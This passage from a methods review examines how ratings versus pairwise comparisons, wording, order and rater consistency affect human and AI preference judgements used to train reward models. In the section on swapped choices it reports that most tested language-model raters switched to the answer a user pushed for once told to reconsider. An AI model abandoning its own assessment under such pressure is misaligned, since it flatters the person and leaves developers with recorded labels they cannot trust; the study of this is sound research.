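Bansal and colleagues changed both the scale and the mode. They had Alpaca-7B write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions, then had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, rate 24,600 answers from 1 to 7 and compare 46,500 pairs. For 500 pairs, they also hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Thirteen people rated the answers and a separate group of 13 compared the pairs, with four people judging each answer and four judging each pair.

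Bansal and colleagues turned the ratings into verdicts so they could check them against the direct comparisons. If answer A got a 5 and answer B a 4, the verdict was A, and if both got a 5, it was "equal". The comparisons had the same three possible outcomes. The two methods gave different verdicts on 59.4% of the pairs judged by humans and 58.0% of about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5. (These figures are from the paper's tables; its introduction swaps them.) With GPT-4 as the rater, the rate was 50%.

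These percentages sound as if people contradict themselves more often than not. But they count it as a disagreement when one method produces a tie and the other a winner. We can separate those cases from real reversals by adding up the cells of the paper's tables:

| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both tied | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Ratings tied, comparison had a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
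| Ratings had a winner, comparison tied | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two methods favored opposite answers in only 14.2% of the pairs judged by people and 8.9% of those judged by GPT-3.5. Ties account for about three quarters of the disagreement between the methods when people judged, and 85% when GPT-3.5 did.

A mismatch involving a tie can occur without any change in preference. A rater who thinks one answer is slightly better might still give both a 5, because a seven-point scale has no room for small differences, and then pick the better one when she has to compare them. This was probably common, since about 80% of answers scored above 4 and GPT-3.5 mostly gave 5s and 6s. When measuring agreement between raters, Bansal and colleagues also rounded the average of three people's scores to a whole number. If they did the same here, answers averaging 5.33 and 4.67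 would count as tied.

Ties in the comparisons had a different origin. The form for human raters included an "equally good/bad" option with a note to use it sparingly, which would have discouraged people from reporting that they saw no difference. The prompt for GPT-3.5 didn't include a tie option. The model compared every pair twice, once in each order, and Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie if its pick changed, which happened for 47.1% of pairs. These ties mean that the order of the answers decided the model's pick, not that the model judged the answers equally good.

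### How much disagreement we should expect

Opposite winners are better evidence of a changed preference than ties, but noise can also produce them. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and each method independently finds it 75% of the time. The methods disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$$

If two methods each pick the better answer 75% of the time and their errors are independent, they will name opposite winners for 37.5% of pairs, even if neither favors a particular kind of answer. In Bansal's study, when scoring and comparing both named a winner, they disagreed on 34% of pairs judged by people and 38% of pairs judged by GPT-3.5. Random error alone could produce these rates if each method picked the better answer 78% of the time with people and 74% of the time with GPT-3.5.

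This doesn't prove that the reversals were noise, because the expected rate depends on more than average accuracy. Some pairs are easier than others. Let m be the average chance of finding the better answer and s² the variance of that chance across pairs, and assume that both methods find any given pair equally hard. The expected disagreement is then

$$2\left[m(1-m) - s^2\right]$$

If both methods always get the easy half of the pairs right and guess at random on the other half, average accuracy is still 75%, but the methods disagree on only 25% of pairs. A disagreement rate of 34% would then be more than noise alone would produce. As with gambles, the right baseline is how often each method disagrees with itself when repeated.

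The closest figure Bansal and colleagues reported is the agreement between one person's comparisons and the majority verdict of three others, which was 62.7%. This figure gives full credit for the same verdict and half credit when exactly one of the two verdicts is a tie. In the table above, ratings and comparisons gave the same verdict for 40.6% of the human pairs, and exactly one method had a tie for another 45.0%, so their agreement by the same rule was 40.6 + 22.5 = 63.1%. People's ratings therefore agreed with their comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons agreed with the majority verdict of three others.

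The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the 62.7% involves a single person's verdict, whereas the 63.1% compares two verdicts that each combined three people's judgements. Combined verdicts are less noisy, so they should have agreed more often if the two methods measured the same thing. The method may therefore have some effect, but it must be far smaller than 59.4%, because people who used the same method also disagreed often.

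Bansal and colleagues found that the rate of disagreement between methods was stable, but their robustness checks don't measure how much disagreement noise alone would produce. When they drew different groups of three from the four human raters, the rate varied with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. Changing how much randomness they allowed in GPT-3.5's answers also made little difference.

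Another calculation suggests that the pairs were hard to judge. If the two methods were unrelated but produced the same shares of ties and winners as in the study, they would disagree on about 67% of the pairs judged by people and 62% of those judged by GPT-3.5. The actual rates, 59.4% and 58.0%, are only a little better than chance. That is less surprising given that both answers in every pair came from the same small model. When people's ratings favored one answer, the average gap in score was 1.58 points if the comparison agreed and 1.28 if it favored the other answer. One person's rating of a single answer differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average. Many of the gaps between answers were therefore no larger than the gaps between raters.

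An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to Hsee's design. Raters saw two answers together and scored each from 1 to 7, so the form of the reply was the same as in the single ratings and only the number of answers in view changed. These scores disagreed with the single ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. We can't say how much the second answer contributed to this without knowing how often two rounds of single ratings disagree with each other, which might also be on half the pairs or more. If they rarely disagree, seeing a second answer would account for nearly all of the difference between single ratings and comparisons, and the form of the reply would hardly matter.

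### Density, accuracy and what raters notice

Bansal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what raters look for. According to the abstract, people give higher ratings to denser answers but prefer accuracy when they compare two answers. The paper's first detailed example suggests the opposite. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither answer contained a blank. One was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges, and the other was a longer story in which the two people end up sharing the juice.

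The short answer got ratings of 4, 4 and 5, and the story got 2, 1 and 2. One person who rated the story listed the rules it broke, including the word limit. Yet two of the three people who compared the answers chose the story, and one of them called the short answer "kind of boring in comparison". The paper says the comparers liked the story for its density and the raters penalized it for the same reason, an explanation that contradicts the paper's abstract.

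Hsee's explanation fits this example better than a general taste for density or accuracy does. A rater can check a word limit without seeing another answer, but she notices that an answer is dull only when she sees a livelier one. In the Age of Empires answers, too, copying was easy to spot in a single answer, but missing detail was not. If this holds generally, ratings should favor answers that follow explicit instructions, and comparisons should give more weight to qualities with no obvious standard, such as detail or wit.

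However, both examples come from a set of 50 instructions on which Bansal and colleagues asked raters to explain their choices, and they don't report how often each pattern appeared. In the larger dataset's human comparisons, the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, which doesn't suggest a simple preference for length. One could test Hsee's explanation by telling raters in advance what a typical answer to each instruction contains, as he did with distortion in CD changers, and seeing whether their ratings move closer to the comparison results.

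### Each method favors the model trained on it

Bansal and colleagues' better evidence for a method effect comes from training one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers by Alpaca-7B. People then judged these picks against answers by DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. With ties counted as half a win, Alpaca's answers won 33.9% of comparisons when no reward model chose among them, 39.2% when the rating-trained model chose, and 45.1% when the comparison-trained model chose.

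When people rated the answers one at a time instead, the comparison-trained model lost its lead, improving Alpaca's win rate by 4.3 percentage points while the rating-trained model improved it by 5. Bansal and colleagues also ran several versions with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In the table, positive numbers mean the comparison-trained model had the higher win rate, and negative numbers mean the rating-trained model did.

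| Version | Judged by comparison | Judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| People as judges | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge, smaller reward models | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| The same, with ratings converted into pairs before training | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge, Alpaca retrained on the selected answers | +1.3 | −1.0 |

In every row, the model trained on a method does better when judges use that method. Ordinary noise in the training data wouldn't produce this, because it would make one reward model less accurate, and that model should then lose under both methods. There were almost twice as many comparisons as ratings, but a reward model that was better for that reason should have won under both methods. In the third row, the ratings and the comparisons went through the same training formula, so a difference between formulas can't be responsible.

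The pattern is more convincing than any single number. With 553 instructions, chance alone moves a win rate by about 2 points in either direction, so the −0.7 in the first row is no evidence that people's ratings favored the rating-trained model. The human judgements show only that the comparison-trained model's lead was larger when people compared answers than when they rated them. In the next two rows, where the reversals are clearer, GPT-3.5 both supplied the training feedback and judged the results. A reward model may have learned patterns that appear in GPT-3.5's comparisons but not in its ratings, and then scored well on comparisons because GPT-3.5 was also the judge. None of the reward models were trained on human judgements. The four versions also used the same GPT-3.5 feedback, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

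Developers can't settle which kind of feedback is better with a test that uses one of them. A team that both trains and evaluates with comparisons will tend to conclude that comparisons work best.

### The same people using both methods

Differences between Bansal's two groups of raters could have added to the disagreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people use both methods, though to judge paintings rather than AI outputs. (They mistakenly write that Bansal's raters also used both methods.) They recruited 15 experts and assigned five to each of three kinds of Chinese painting, with 50 paintings per kind. Each expert rated their 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compared 612 pairs on each quality.

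Zhao and colleagues then ranked the paintings by each expert's ratings and again by the same expert's comparisons. Experts agreed with one another more when they compared. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, agreement averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of quality and kind of painting, and the difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

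Part of this advantage could come from quantity, since each expert made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings. But Zhao and colleagues report that it remained when they used equal numbers of judgements. Ratings also can't rank the paintings finely, because with 50 paintings and only five possible scores, an average of at least ten paintings must share each score. Experts may also use the scale differently, with one giving a 4 where another would give a 3, but this doesn't affect comparisons.

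The study is good evidence that comparisons are less noisy, at least when experts judge art. It doesn't show how often an expert's comparisons contradicted her own ratings, or whether the two methods favored different kinds of painting. If the same superficial feature sways everyone who compares, agreement will go up but the results will get worse. For AI outputs, Zhao and colleagues cite work by Song and others on machine translation, in which people also agreed more when they judged translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time.

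### AI raters that score singly and in pairs

Language models make it easier to hold the rater constant. A researcher can repeatedly give the same model the same answers in both formats, with no record of its earlier verdicts. The results don't necessarily apply to people, but they matter anyway because developers now use AI raters in place of people for much evaluation and training. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that an answer with a lower score from an AI rater may still beat a higher-scoring one in a direct comparison, even when the rater sees the pair in both orders.

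Coarse scores are one reason for such mismatches. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the AI rater could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two answers to the same question got identical scores 67% of the time. When the rater scored several answers to pick the best, at least two tied for the top score in 99% of cases. GPT-5 then judged 7,000 pairs both ways. When comparing answers, it almost always picked a winner, even though the prompt allowed ties, and these comparisons recovered information about quality that was missing from the scores.

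*The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that winning a comparison meant much less. It tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On a 10-point scale, their scores for paired answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on average, and neither model's scores differed significantly between the two sets of answers. Both models still picked winners when comparing answers, but for many questions with almost equal scores, the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

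When a rater gives two answers the same score but prefers one in a direct comparison, the preference may reflect a real difference or an arbitrary choice. Repeating the comparison helps distinguish the two, because arbitrary choices tend to change. But a rater can still choose the wrong answer every time by consistently favoring something irrelevant.

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested AI raters of recorded speech on 80 spoken sentences, each in two versions that differed only in volume, by 6 decibels. All five raters that could compare clips favored the louder version, by 58% to 42% on average with ties split evenly. One of them, SQ-LLM, gave the two versions identical scores when it heard them separately but favored the louder one 59% of the time when it compared them. Its scores were whole numbers from 1 to 5, which were probably too coarse to show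 such a slight preference.

The preference for fuller wording was stronger. Huo and colleagues used 149 pairs of clips in which the same speaker read a sentence from Wikipedia and a simpler sentence with the same meaning. The raters chose the fuller sentence 71% of the time. Adding silence to the simpler clip, or playing it twice, didn't make it win, so the raters weren't just rewarding length. When they scored clips one at a time, they showed no consistent preference for fuller sentences. For the two raters whose results the paper gives, single scores were barely correlated with comparisons of the same clips (0.14 and 0.10).

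Human listeners chose the fuller sentence 55% of the time, which could be chance, so the raters were giving wording too much weight. But the same listeners preferred the louder clip 61% of the time, slightly more than the raters did. People heard the clips only in pairs, so we don't know whether they would have ignored volume when hearing one clip at a time, as the raters did.

Scoring one clip and comparing two can each reveal a preference that the other misses. Huo and colleagues conclude that comparisons expose small preferences that single scores hide, and the results for one rater, UniSRM, fit that conclusion. It gave clips with and without a second of added silence at each end the same score 86% of the time, but rejected the padded clip in more than nine comparisons out of ten. Their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show the opposite. Adding silence to the beginning and end of a clip raised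 its score by about half a point out of 10 when Gemini heard it alone, but Gemini showed almost no preference in comparisons.

*The Comparative Trap* (2024) found that comparing answers made an AI rater less accurate on adversarial examples, which are designed to mislead it. Its accuracy was 36% when it compared two answers and 52% when it scored them singly. Asking it to reason before comparing raised accuracy only to 40%. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so noise can't explain the 36%. The rater preferred something about the worse answers, and seeing them next to better ones seems to have strengthened that preference. For ordinary answers, such as those GPT-5 judged, comparing may still be more accurate.

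Whether the rater can decline to choose also affects the results. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models' own values rather than their ratings of answers. The researchers asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, such as truthfulness or privacy, and compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. When they let the models answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking to remove weak preferences, the correlation for one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When they also allowed these answers in the dilemmas, many models hardly ever made a choice, which left too little to compare, and correlations fell to around zero or below.

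How close the two answers are in quality may matter as much as any of these design choices. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that an AI rater's inconsistencies, and its disagreements with people, depend on the difference in quality within each pair. The pairs that add most to the overall inconsistency are often the least important for ranking, since little is lost by putting two nearly equal answers in the wrong order. A disagreement rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the method. Bansal's pairs came from a single small model. A study that paired that model's answers with a much better model's would probably find far less disagreement, even if it asked raters the same questions.

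## Wording, order, reference answers and repeated questions

Raters' judgements can change even when the response format stays the same, for example when an experimenter rewords the question, shows the answers in a different order, or plays them aloud. As with gambles, the baseline for these effects is how often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed.

### Asking the same question again

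*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly measured, on a small sample, how often people repeat their preferences. Participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, but only one drew on facts about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times for 68.0% of the pairs. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it slightly better, but with so few pairs that difference could be chance.

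If we ignore ties and errors on the two occasions are unrelated, we would expect people who have stable preferences and express them correctly four times out of five to give the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). But that rate would also fit people whose preferences changed over the three days.

The other 32% includes people who switched to "about the same", so fewer than 32% may have switched from one answer to the other. In Bansal's results, ratings and comparisons favored opposite answers for 34% of the pairs where both methods produced a winner. If people contradict themselves nearly that often when they answer the same question twice, the change of method may have added little disagreement. But the repeated questions were put to only ten people and used a different set of answers, so they can't settle this.

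Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which a person gave an identical answer to an identical prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted these cases into four types, each of which they would handle differently:

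| Type of response | Cases | Example | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but answers anyway | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
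| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, here not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Train on it |

A 33-point gap in scores could come from a non-attitude or a constructed preference, so Ghafouri and colleagues also judged whether anyone could plausibly care about the exchange. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but this doesn't independently confirm the classification, because they had used the content to make it. Someone who rates a greeting 10 and later 100 might also have been comparing it with whatever she had rated just before.

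The 44 cases also don't show how often people fail to repeat a score, because the search left out everyone whose scores were less than 15 points apart. In the paper's broader count, 136 of 683 pairs with very similar prompts had scores at least 15 points apart. But the AI's answers were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs. In the rest, the rater may have given different scores because one answer was better.

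### Changing the words

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for telling genuine preferences from the other types. A developer can repeat a question, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or see whether a rater takes a coherent position across related questions. They tried the first check on PRISM. They tried the second on PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored requests to an AI from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. These people judged requests rather than AI answers, so the results may not apply to judgements of helpfulness or style.

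The dataset contained three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent:

| Subject of the requests | Average scores for the two wordings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

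Across the three pairs, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points, and one person scored one reactor request 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such gaps as constructed preferences, meaning that people react to the wording instead of the underlying request.

Only the reactor requests show a clear method effect, an average shift of about 15 points. For the app requests, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points, yet the averages hardly moved. The wording might have pushed people in opposite directions, but nobody rated the same wording twice, so we can't rule out response noise.

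The requests may also differ in substance. One version of the app request ruled out exploiting the weaknesses, while the other asked for detailed steps. A rater who thought the second was more harmful may have been responding to a real difference between them. A single researcher judged which requests were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that others might disagree.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded requests. Mean scores for the two wordings in a pair differed by an average of 17.7 points, but the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. Their materials also varied the question itself, asking either how much people liked an AI answer or how much they preferred it. This would have directly tested the effect of question wording on ratings of AI outputs, but the results cover only the harm ratings. Wu cites work by Hatgis-Kessell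 and others in which simple changes to wording or display shifted raters' preferences.

### Removing inconsistent raters

If some raters have no real preferences, removing them should make the remaining judgements more meaningful. Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They also report there that it moved average ratings by more than 13 points, but the body of the paper shows that 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

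The changed verdicts come from a simulation. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, rather than from everyone, changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Some of these changes may be sampling error, because groups of five will sometimes disagree about a close case even when they come from the same pool.

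A more serious problem is what "inconsistent" means here. The researchers didn't measure whether people repeated their answers. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random groups of her ratings}}$$

A score near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are.

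Suppose two people rate ten prompts, five harmless and five about self-harm. The first person rates all the self-harm prompts 90 and the rest 10. The second rates only the two most dangerous self-harm prompts 90 and everything else 10. On the self-harm theme, the inconsistency score is 0 for the first person and about 1.7 for the second. Yet both might give the same ratings if asked again. The second person distinguishes between prompts that the first treats alike, and gives a lower average rating (26 versus 50). Removing the second person would make the dataset stricter without removing any noise.

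This could explain the strong negative correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues think it shows that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness. Carelessness could also produce it, since people who click at random will average around 50, even on prompts that most people rate 80. We could distinguish these explanations by looking at the harmless prompts. Careless raters should score them too high, while permissive raters should score them as low as everyone else does, or lower.

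Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so removing inconsistent raters wouldn't obviously exclude a particular demographic group. It would still select people with stricter views about harm, which is the opinion the dataset is supposed to measure. The results show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters have more genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

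### Reading an answer or hearing it

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested whether people judge an AI's words differently when they hear them rather than read them. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two answers. One group of 48 people read the answers, and another of 46 heard them in a computer-generated voice. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text, received the answers one after the other, and rated them on the same slider from 1 to 100. Each answer got about nine ratings in each format.

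Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what we would expect by chance. But agreement within each group was also barely above chance. For 30 of the prompts, the researchers repeatedly split each group at random and checked whether the two halves favored the same answer. The halves agreed 54% of the time for readers and 56% for listeners. Each half had only four or five ratings per answer, so full groups should agree somewhat more often. Even so, the 53% figure by itself is weak evidence that hearing the answers changed anyone's preference.

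The individual ratings provide better evidence. Neither format consistently favored one answer in a pair, but a statistical model fit significantly better when it allowed the effect of format to differ between prompts. Across prompts, the estimated effect of format on the gap between the two ratings had a standard deviation of about 13 points. Format therefore seems to matter for some prompts, but its effects cancel out across the whole set.

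Length may be one reason, since each standard deviation of extra length raised ratings by 4.9 points among readers but only 3.5 among listeners. In response to a request for an interesting fact about fish, one answer gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers rated the longer answer 82 and the shorter one 48, while listeners rated them 58 and 91. Listeners, unlike readers, can't skim the extra facts. This prompt produced the largest disagreement of the 100, so chance probably exaggerated the difference.

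When listeners said they preferred one answer, their ratings of the two also differed by less, an average of 28 points compared with 42 for readers. Follow-up tests with other voices suggest that flat delivery accounts for part of this gap between audio and text, because the gap was smaller with the most expressive voice, though it persisted with two others. A developer who counts only rating differences above a fixed size as real preferences would therefore discard more of the listeners' judgements than the readers'.

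### Which answer comes first

In the same experiment, people rated the answer they received second slightly higher, by an estimated 2.6 points. The effect was about the same for readers and listeners. Broukhim and colleagues varied the order, so the effect shouldn't have biased their averages much, but a few points can change which answer one person rates higher when the two are close.

Order has a much larger effect on some AI raters. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) presented pairs of answers in both orders and found that AI raters chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Guessing alone would make the two percentages equal, so the difference of about 11 percentage points is a rough estimate of the bias towards the first answer, and much of the rest could be noise.

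The effect of order varies widely between models and tasks. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), AI raters chose between texts by people and texts by language models. Order decided the result in 8% to 84% of choices, depending on the set, with a median of 40% across the 27 sets. Order can also partly hide a preference. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when order made no difference.

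Other AI raters favor the second answer. When *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) moved the answer people preferred from first place to second, the AI rater's agreement with people rose from 63.0% to 69.3%. If the preferred answer came first half the time and there were no ties, the rater would choose the second answer about 53% of the time. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three models favored the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time.

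The effect of position can also be small. When AI raters ranked five answers in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), an answer's chance of coming top ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, where 20% would mean no effect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models are also sensitive to the order of listed options. Most favored the first option over the last, but one did the opposite. Because the size and direction of the effect vary, a correction estimated for one model could make another model's judgements worse.

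### When someone swaps the rater's choice

Wu tested how firmly people hold on to a choice they have just made. He had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of AI answers from a dataset published by Anthropic and explain some of their choices. For four of each person's pairs, the explanation page secretly showed only the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Psychologists call failing to notice such a swap "choice blindness."

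People said that the wrong answer was on the page in only 9% of the 200 swaps. In one case, a rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped answer as specific and accurate even though it contained factual errors. Wu used language models to classify what each explanation was based on, and then checked the results by hand:

| Basis of the explanation | Share of swaps |
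|---|---|
| Rater said the answer was not the one she had chosen | 9.0% |
| The answer she had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21.0% |
| General praise that could fit either answer | 35.5% |

The 91% who didn't report the swap therefore include many who gave reasons that fit their original choice. Some may have written from memory without looking closely at the page. Others may have noticed but not wanted to complain to whoever was paying them. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, many of them only in a questionnaire afterwards. People clearly defended the rejected answer in only about a fifth of cases.

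The swap took place after people had chosen, so an ordinary dataset would still have recorded their original choices. To find out whether the swap had changed their preferences, Wu would have had to ask them to compare the same answers again. Such a change is plausible, because he cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices. But a rater who didn't notice a swap may still have had a preference when she chose.

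Wu also ran a similar test on fifteen language models. After a model had picked an answer and given its reasons, he told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this, while the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time. In another version, the models first gave their choice without reasons. Acceptance then rose significantly for four models, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still caught nearly every false statement. Apparently, some models rely on their written reasons to recognize the false statement, while others can work from the original answers.

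Pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but added that he thought the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The two answers had not changed, yet the thirteen models with valid data accepted the other answer at a median rate of 91.4%. A developer who discusses a judgement with an AI rater before recording it could therefore end up recording their own preference instead of the rater's.

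Wu randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a training dataset and trained reward models on the results. He measured how much higher, on average, a reward model scored the answers people had preferred than the ones they had rejected. This gap halved when he flipped about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy fell much less. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30%.

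Much of this is expected from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B, which corresponds to a lead of 2.2 points. If we flip 16.3% of the labels at random, about 77% of them favor A, and the lead falls to 1.2 points. A still scores higher than B, so a test that checks only which answer scores higher won't detect any change. If we flip half the labels, they no longer contain any information about which answer raters prefer, and Wu found that choosing the highest-scoring answer was then no better than choosing one at random. The reward model's scores for the chosen answers still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so those scores couldn't be used to tell that the model was useless.

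These results describe random errors. They don't measure how many labels people get wrong, and we can't estimate that rate from the 91% of swaps that went unreported. A method effect could also put B above A where random flipping would only narrow the gap.

### Judging everything against one reference answer

With gambles, it matters which quantity the experimenter holds fixed, as the differences between certainty and probability equivalents show. The nearest counterpart for AI outputs is to compare every output with the same reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of reference R shouldn't affect the order of A and B, because its score cancels out:

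$$\left[r(A) - r(R)\right] - \left[r(B) - r(R)\right] = r(A) - r(B)$$

None of the studies of AI outputs described so far tests this prediction directly. Bansal and colleagues compared the answers their reward models picked with answers from a single model, DaVinci-003, but didn't repeat the test with answers from another model. So we have to rely on what experiments with other kinds of options suggest.

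By Hsee's reasoning, a long reference answer would make raters notice what other answers leave out, while a reference with a mistake might make them check the other answers for the same mistake. Raters could then rank the same answers differently depending on which of two reasonable references they saw.

The order could also change because some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose A and B are equally good, and both are slightly better than the reference. A resembles the reference, so raters easily see that it is better and choose it 80% of the time. B has a different style, so the comparison is harder and raters choose it only 60% of the time. The formula would put A about 1 point ahead of B. If the reference were replaced with a similar answer that is slightly better than both, A might win 20% of comparisons and B 40%, which would put B about 1 point ahead. These percentages are invented,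 but the principle is the one Shubatt and Yang used to explain why changing the units reverses the values people give to bets.

A developer could instead anchor a rating scale, for example by showing raters a sample answer and telling them it deserves a 4 out of 7. This should reduce differences in how people use the scale. But if raters start from the 4 and adjust too little, as Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people do when they price a bet, their scores would cluster around 4. A different sample answer could also make different qualities stand out, as a different reference answer could.

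Neither procedure exactly matches stating a certainty equivalent, because the rater doesn't adjust one option until it is as good as the other. A closer counterpart would be to have her add or remove material from one answer until she liked both equally. The simpler case of a fixed reference could be tested directly by having people compare the same outputs against each of two references and repeat some of the comparisons unchanged. The reference would matter if the ranking of the outputs changed more between references than between repeats.

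## How the method of asking enters the reward model

Once raters have answered, the developer has to turn their answers into training targets. With ratings, the usual way is regression. The reward model predicts a number for each answer, and training reduces the squared difference between that number and the rating. With comparisons, training reduces the Bradley-Terry error, which depends only on how far the chosen answer leads. For an answer x with rating s, or a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, the errors are

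$$\text{regression: } \left(r(x) - s\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Bradley-Terry: } -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(c) - r(d))}}$$

If three people rate the same answer 3, 4 and 5, the squared error is smallest when the model predicts 4, so regression trains the model to predict the average rating. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores for the same prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so the scores themselves can end up almost anywhere. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on comparisons, and its scores on a standard test ran from −33.5 to 2.7. Models they trained on ratings from 0 to 4 mostly gave scores within that 0-to-4 range. A developer can use a ratings-trained model to throw out every answer that scores below 3, but can use the comparison-trained model only to rank answers to the same prompt.

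### Ties, strong preferences and strict raters

If two answers both get a rating of 3, regression trains the reward model to give them similar scores, so a tie is as informative as any other result. The basic Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner and a loser. A developer could count a tie as half a win for each answer, which makes equal scores the best fit, but many drop tied pairs.

Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to compare each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They averaged the three most similar ratings, rounded the result, and dropped the pair if it came to 0. For example, if two people thought the first answer slightly better and one thought the second slightly better, the average was −⅓, which rounds to 0. This rule removed 22% of pairs, and they dropped another 10% because the ratings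 were too far apart. In some of the dropped pairs, each answer was presumably better in a different way, and the method of asking matters most for such pairs. The reward model still has to rank answers like these, and it does so using what it learned from clearer cases.

Regression on ratings uses the strength of a preference directly, since ratings of 5 and 2 are further apart than ratings of 4 and 3. Bradley-Terry training infers strength from how often raters agree. If every rater prefers answer A to answer B, widening the gap between their scores always reduces the training error, so no finite gap is large enough. A small flaw that every rater notices can therefore lower an answer's score more than a serious flaw that a quarter of them miss.

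This difference can reverse the order of two answers even if nobody's preferences depend on the method. Suppose three people rate answer A 4, 4 and 1, and answer B 3, 3 and 4, respectively. Two of the three would choose A in a comparison, so Bradley-Terry training puts A ahead by about 0.7 points. But B has the higher average rating, 3.3 against 3.0, so regression puts B ahead. If a model trained on ratings disagrees with one trained on comparisons, that alone doesn't show that the raters contradicted themselves.

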